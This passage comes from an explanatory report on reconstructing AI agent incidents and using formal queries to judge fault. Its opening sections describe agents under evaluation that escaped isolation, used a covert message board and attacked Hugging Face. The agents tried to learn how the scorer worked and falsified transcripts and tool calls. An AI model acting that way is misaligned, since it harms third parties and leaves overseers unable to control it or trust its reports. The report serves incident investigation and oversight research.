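In the most prominent recent case, investigators did not use any of these replay methods as their main tool. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

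The investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. They then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading.

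Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, they were trying to solve their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant models, datasets and solutions. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

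METR bases its conclusion on what the agents already knew and believed. They had worked out how to generate the expected answers, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. Information about the scorer would therefore have helped them much more than additional answers. Their messages and reasoning fit this explanation, as does their effort to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI's broader description is compatible with it, since fooling the scorer was a way to pass the evaluation.

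The investigators could have tested this explanation with a controlled rerun, telling some agents that nobody would check how they obtained their answers and measuring whether they still turned to Hugging Face. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated and restricted access to, so METR could not query it and could only infer the motive from the records.

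METR describes keyword searches, AI classifiers, random samples and close reading of selected passages, none of which is a formal method. The agents built their message board in a store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so a rule that allowed installation would have allowed the message board too. A proof about the surrounding code could have shown whether anything one agent wrote to the store could reach another agent, but an engineer would have had to ask that specific question.

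A simple version of the factual query might also have helped check the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Rerunning simple commands and comparing the outputs would catch such a mismatch automatically, unless the agent had also falsified the output to match the command. METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind of falsification, but could not rule out subtler ones.

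METR's transcripts were also incomplete, covering by its estimate a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no instance of them lying but could not rule it out.

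The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI says it trained some of the agents while an earlier message board was available to them, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that they learned to use one in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that such work could take weeks or months.

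### How far to trust stated reasoning

METR relied heavily on chains of thought, whereas *Replication of Agentic Security Events* disregards agents' accounts of their own actions. These positions are partly compatible. An explanation that an agent gives after the incident is new text, and nothing ensures that it reflects the process that produced the action. A chain of thought comes before the action, and the model takes it as input when selecting the action, so it could have influenced the result.

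An agent's written reasoning may still be incomplete or misleading, because the agent can write down one reason and act on another, or act on a motive it never wrote down. Incriminating statements deserve more weight than innocent ones, for much the same reason that courts take admissions seriously. The agents at OpenAI wrote openly about cheating and faking their transcripts, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen this reasoning.

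METR is unsure why the agents were so frank in their reasoning. It mentions that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may have left the agents little reason to learn to disguise them. Another agent's remark, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the agents were frank only because they thought nobody was reading. If so, agents that expect an audience may be less frank. An investigator should therefore find out whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning during training.

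An agent's actions can corroborate its written reasoning. If it writes that it wants to fool a transcript check and then spends hours building a tool to falsify transcripts, both the text and the work are evidence of that motive. The investigator can also test whether the reasoning affected the action by deleting part of it and rerunning the agent. Suppose the refund agent wrote "this customer is a VIP, so the limit does not apply" just before it paid. If deleting that sentence reduces the harmful reruns from 18 of 20 to 3 of 20, the sentence mattered. If it reduces them only to 17, the stated reason probably had little to do with the payment, although the investigator should check whether the agent wrote the same thing again a few lines later in the reruns.

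Such edits need care, because models respond to who appears to be speaking as well as to the words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented the same false claim either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Changing only the source raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who moves a sentence from the agent's reasoning into the customer's message changes both where the sentence appears and who appears to be saying it.

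## Human review: choosing the questions and reporting the finding

A solver can prove what an agent would have done, and reruns can estimate it, but a person still has to choose what to ask. Judson and colleagues italicize every human step in their procedure. The investigator picks the moment in the log, decides whether to ask about the real event or an imagined one, sets the scenario and the behaviour, and chooses whether to ask what the agent would do or what it might do. The investigator also decides when to stop and what the answers mean for fault. The researchers deliberately limited automation so that people without technical training could see how each answer relates to its question.

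These choices can make the same agent look careful or careless. In the second crash at the junction, the log shows a right signal, a distance of 12 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second. Suppose each side hires an expert, and both produce correct proofs that keep the signal and speed as logged but vary the distance. The owner's expert proves that the controller would have waited if the other car had been 0 to 7 metres away, and reports that the controller gives way to nearby traffic. The injured driver's expert proves that it would have moved at any distance from 8 to 20 metres, and reports that it pulls out in front of cars 8 metres away.

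### How a true answer can mislead

The owner's range ends at 7 metres, just short of the 7.5 metres at which the controller changes its decision. A reader who sees only "always waits from 0 to 7 metres" can't tell whether the expert had a good reason to stop at 7. If investigators widen each range until the answer changes and report where that happens, the expert has little room to choose a convenient limit. They could then write, "The car waits for a signalling car up to 7.5 metres away, or 1.5 seconds at this speed."

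A range can also be wide enough to include irrelevant scenarios. If the other car's speed is unrestricted, it is true that the controller might pull out with that car one metre away, but the car in the solver's example may be parked or reversing away. The answer alone would alarm a jury, and printing the example next to it makes it obvious what the car was doing.

A selective list of questions is harder to spot. An expert might run forty queries and report the five that help the client. All five answers would still be true, because running other queries doesn't make a proof less certain, but together they could give a false picture of the agent. In a statistical study, this selection would also produce false findings by chance. Reruns of language-model agents have both problems, because an estimated harm rate may favor the client only by chance.

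Stopping early has a similar effect. In the soid crash study, the question about the signal had the same answer for the impatient car and the pathological car. An investigator who stopped there could not have told whether the car was indifferent to crashing or meant to crash. A developer accused of deliberate harm would have a strong reason to stop at that question.

### Opponents, registered questions and reruns

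Courts deal with selective questioning by letting the other side ask questions too. Judson and colleagues designed their method for this kind of adversarial process, and compare a counterexample to the help a human defendant gives in their own defence. If the owner claims that the car gives way to nearby traffic, the other side needs only the case at 8 metres to show how little the claim covers. Both sides need the code and the log, and the process fails when neither wants to raise a question. The car's owner and its manufacturer, for example, might both prefer to blame the other driver's indicator. A safety board or a court-appointed expert could ask the questions they leave out.

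Investigators can also register their questions in advance. Before running any queries, they would deposit a document with the court stating the critical moment, the scenarios, the reason for each limit and what each pattern of answers would mean. Judson and colleagues did part of this in the crash study by working out the expected answers for each type of car. But a fixed list would prevent investigators from following up surprising answers, and being able to do so is the main advantage of questioning an agent step by step. A reasonable compromise is to register the opening questions, label later ones as follow-ups, and disclose every query, including the abandoned ones. This takes little extra work with soid because, as Judson and colleagues explain, each query can be a separate Python script.

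An independent rerun is most useful if the second team receives the code, the log and the question in words, but not the formula. Writing its own formula tests the first team's translation of the question, whereas rerunning the first team's script tests little more than whether the software works. Suppose the question is whether the controller would still have moved if the other car had been closer. One team tries distances of 8 to 12 metres and finds that the controller would always have moved, while the other tries 0 to 12 metres and finds that it would not always have done so. The disagreement shows that the question was too vague to answer.

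### From answers to legal fault

Lawyers want to know whether the crash was an accident or the result of negligence, recklessness or purpose. Judson and colleagues discuss this only in broad terms, because the law on automated decisions is unsettled and intention matters much more in some bodies of law than in others. The following table is therefore a rough guide. Legal definitions vary between countries and between civil and criminal law.

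| Category | Rough legal meaning | Answers that fit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent took reasonable care | It would have waited without the signal, and it does not lie in wait at an empty junction | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the signal |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable person would | As above, but it accepts gaps that a careful driver would refuse | Which gaps a careful driver would refuse |
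| Recklessness | It knowingly took an unjustified risk | No realistic signal or distance would have made it wait | Whether anyone knew of the risk, and whether there was a good reason to take it |
| Purpose | It aimed at the harm | It waits when the way is clear and moves when a crash is likely | Whether a software fault produced the pattern |

None of the three cars in the crash study represents negligence, which is the hardest category to identify from answers alone. Suppose training had set the controller's right-signal threshold at 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5. It would still have waited at 12 metres without a signal, so it would answer both of the researchers' questions the same way as the standard car. The two differ only in the size of the threshold, and a reviewer can't tell from the code how large it should be.

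Physical facts can narrow the dispute. If the car needs 2.5 seconds to clear the junction, the three-second rule leaves half a second to spare. At any gap below 2.5 seconds, the car avoids a collision only if the other driver turns or brakes. A solver can prove that the controller accepts such gaps whenever it detects a right-turn signal. The court must still decide whether a careful driver would rely on the signal at those gaps.

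Recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, and a table of learned values cannot show awareness. The developer may be the one who was aware, and a test report describing crashes at short gaps would be better evidence of that than any query. Behaviour that looks reckless may also be justified. Judson and colleagues decline to call their reckless car's behaviour incorrect in itself, because in an emergency a delay could do more harm than a minor crash. The junction controller has no input for emergencies, so no query of the controller could support such a defence.

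Some liability does not depend on fault. A person who sues over a defective product normally has to prove the defect, not anyone's state of mind. In such a case, a proof that a health program miscalculates BMI for every patient would matter more than any evidence of purpose. Where the law does consider intention, intention mostly affects how severe the penalty is. Judson and colleagues observe that a law that punishes an unintentional offence almost always punishes the intentional version too, usually as heavily as it can.

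### Who answers for the agent

These categories describe how the agent behaved, but a program cannot pay damages or go to prison. Judson and colleagues assume that responsibility lies with whoever is behind the program, such as its programmer, seller or owner, or a state. They argue that those who profit from deploying an agent should pay for the harm it does. Just as a business must train its staff to work without causing harm, in their view it must design or train its programs properly. On this view, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that the car met the company's own safety standard. That standard mainly helps the developer predict how a court will judge the car.

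They also describe current programs as "fancy toasters" with no goals of their own. This description fits a table of learned scores better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because employers are often liable for the acts of their employees, who have goals of their own.

Deciding which company is responsible can be harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes the developers of AI agents, the businesses that deploy them and the providers of the underlying models, and argues that all of them need insurance. A reconstruction can help by locating the decisive fault. The shop's refund program failed to reset a manager's approval, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the program, not with the provider of the language model. If an operator had lowered the junction controller's threshold in a settings file, the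 developer would have a similar defence.

Judson and colleagues leave open how a developer's intent should combine with the program's behaviour. A court might punish a developer more severely if both point to deliberate harm, or it might treat the program's behaviour only as evidence of how well the developer's plan worked.

### Whether people understand formal results

The graphical interface for soid hides all the logic. An investigator changes the other cars through menus, asks whether the car might or would have moved or stopped, and receives an answer, with an example where one exists. No study with lawyers is available, so the evidence about whether people understand such answers has to come from studies of other tasks.

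The most relevant experiment is in *STL*, where Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common claim that people can understand rules written in formal logic. They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. Each person judged 30 cases, choosing between three answers: the rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win the game), it allowed the team to lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

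Participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed the team to lose. Both effects were large (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.82 for valid rules and −1.12 for the others).

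Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all of them, and so answered a might-query when the task was a would-query. A reader of an incident report could make the same mistake by taking one example of careful driving as proof that the car is always careful.

Participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones (d = 0.09), so their confidence was almost useless for judging accuracy. The 13 who knew formal methods were equally confident either way. Participants with more experience scored somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28). Most participants preferred rules in plain English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The experiment was a game with a small cash reward, which is very different from a court case, and an investigator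 using soid reads answers rather than rules. Still, the experiment shows that translating a formula into English does not ensure that people understand it.

People also make mistakes when they write the formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a language for stating how events should follow one another. The paper warns that a tool will check a property even if the person who wrote it misunderstands it. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants had more trouble translating English into logic than the reverse.

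Examples from a solver can be hard to interpret as well. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a software verifier of that name, reports that the verifier's counterexamples can run to hundreds of steps and that engineers without formal training find them effectively opaque. It calls interpreting them the main obstacle in practice, ahead of installation and speed. In *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026), a survey of 16 experienced users, participants reported difficulty interpreting failed proofs and checking that a formal model matched the protocol they had in mind. The specification of what counts as correct can also be long. *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) describes a pilot study in which six experts looked for the flaw that blocked verification of about 40 lines of Java, which had a specification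 of about 50 lines.

The word "verified" can mislead people. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) suggests that users do not know what formal verification is and that some equate it with security. A jury that hears of a "formally verified finding" might likewise assume that someone has proved the car safe, or its owner guilty. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' mathematical proofs. Students who had doubted a proof did not immediately become more confident when the system marked the whole proof as verified. Their confidence rose after they checked that each formal step matched what they meant. It would be sensible for a judge to check a finding in the same way, although the students' ratings measured confidence, not accuracy.

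People can feel they understand something better than they do. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes a reading aid for court judgments that saved people time and made them feel they understood a decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. Judges may also object in principle to imagined scenarios. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) cites a study of how judges respond to counterfactual explanations of a risk score. The study's title begins "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" An investigator should be ready to answer this objection, for instance by pointing out that courts already ask what would have happened but for the defendant's act.

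None of these studies tested accident investigators, or anyone else, on answers about a real incident. Researchers could run such a test with soid by giving investigators a set of true answers about a crash and asking which conclusions follow.

### Writing up a finding

A report should show exactly what the investigator proved and let another expert repeat the work. The table shows a possible template, filled in for the second crash. Its range is based on the assumption that the car's sensor measures distance to within 0.5 metres and speed to within 0.2 metres per second, which both sides can check.

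| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Question in words | If the other car had not been signalling right, would the controller have waited at every distance and speed within the sensor's error? |
| Critical moment | The log entry where `move` becomes true, with a right signal, d = 12 and v = 5 |
| Formula | Scenario: no right signal, 11.5 ≤ d ≤ 12.5, 4.8 ≤ v ≤ 5.2. Behaviour: `move` is false |
| Code and model version | Hashes of the source, the compiled program and the settings file; learned thresholds 1.5 and 3 |
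| Assumptions | The code and log are genuine; the formula covers every path in the scenario; exact arithmetic is close enough; the other car's distance and speed would have been the same without the signal |
| Tool | Z3, with its version, options and running time |
| Answer | Yes. The solver found no case in which the car moves |
| Example scenario | No signal, d = 12, v = 5. The real controller waits when run on these inputs |
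| Not asked | Whether the indicator was really on; whether waiting would have prevented the crash; whether 1.5 seconds is a reasonable gap; why training produced that number |
| Other queries | A full list, with answers, attached |

The template includes an example even when the answer is yes, to show that the proof is not vacuous.

The investigator can then summarise the finding as "Without the right signal, this version of the controller would have waited." It would be wrong to write that the other driver's signal caused the crash, because the query did not cover the other driver or the collision.

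The report should also include a dictionary that defines the formula's terms in ordinary language. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues use one for a robot's logical terms in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. Their system records key events, such as when the robot selects a plan, and traces an action back to the plan and beliefs that led to it. The system works for robots whose beliefs and goals programmers have written explicitly, not for learned policies, but the dictionary would be useful for both. For the junction, an entry might define `right` as "the car's software reported a right signal", so that readers don't assume the indicator was on.

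A common format would also make incidents easier to compare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for the bodies that write standard insurance forms to develop templates for reporting AI incidents and claims. The templates could include the entries above for incidents where someone has analysed the agent's code.

### Checking someone else's finding

A reviewer should first confirm that the hashes match and that the factual query still succeeds, then run the example on the real program. The reviewer should then check the translation of the question into logic. People seem to read logic more reliably than they write it, so a colleague who has not seen the question can put the formula into English, and the reviewer can compare the result with the original question.

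People tend to say yes when asked whether a specification is valid, so Siu and colleagues recommend asking them which of several specifications is valid instead. A reviewer could adapt this by giving a colleague the real formula and a copy with a deliberate error and asking which matches the question.

The reviewer can also check the encoding by changing the program in a way that should reverse the answer. If the reviewer lowers the no-signal threshold from 3 to 2, the controller needs at most 2 × 5.2 = 10.4 metres to move, so it moves throughout the scenario. If the solver still reports that the car always waits, the formula does not depend on the threshold and the encoding is wrong.

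The reviewer can also run the formula through a second solver from a different team, which is easy if the formula is written in SMT-LIB. If one solver finds an example and the other reports that none exists, the reviewer can substitute the example into the formula. If the example satisfies every condition, the report that none exists is wrong. Even when the solvers agree, the formula may not match the question the reviewer meant to ask, and a second solver can't reveal that because it receives the same formula.

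Some solvers can also write out their proof as a certificate for a simpler program to check. For the finding above, a person can check it. The solver has to show that the car cannot move, and without a right signal it moves only if d > 3v. The certificate multiplies each of three conditions by a number and adds them up:

```
1 times  (d - 3v > 0)       the car moves
3 times  (v >= 4.8)         lowest speed in the scenario
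1 times  (-d >= -12.5)      greatest distance in the scenario

sum:     0 > 14.4 - 12.5 = 1.9
```

The sum is false, so the three conditions can't all hold. The 1.9 metres is also the margin by which the car would have waited, and it is far larger than any rounding error. If the formula uses floating-point numbers, the certificate also has to cover any translation of the arithmetic into operations on single bits.

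A certificate does not protect against a mistake in the scenario. If the sensor's lowest plausible speed were 3.8 metres per second and someone had typed 4.8, the certificate would still be valid, but the finding would be false. At the lower speed, the controller needs only 11.4 metres, so it would have moved at 12.
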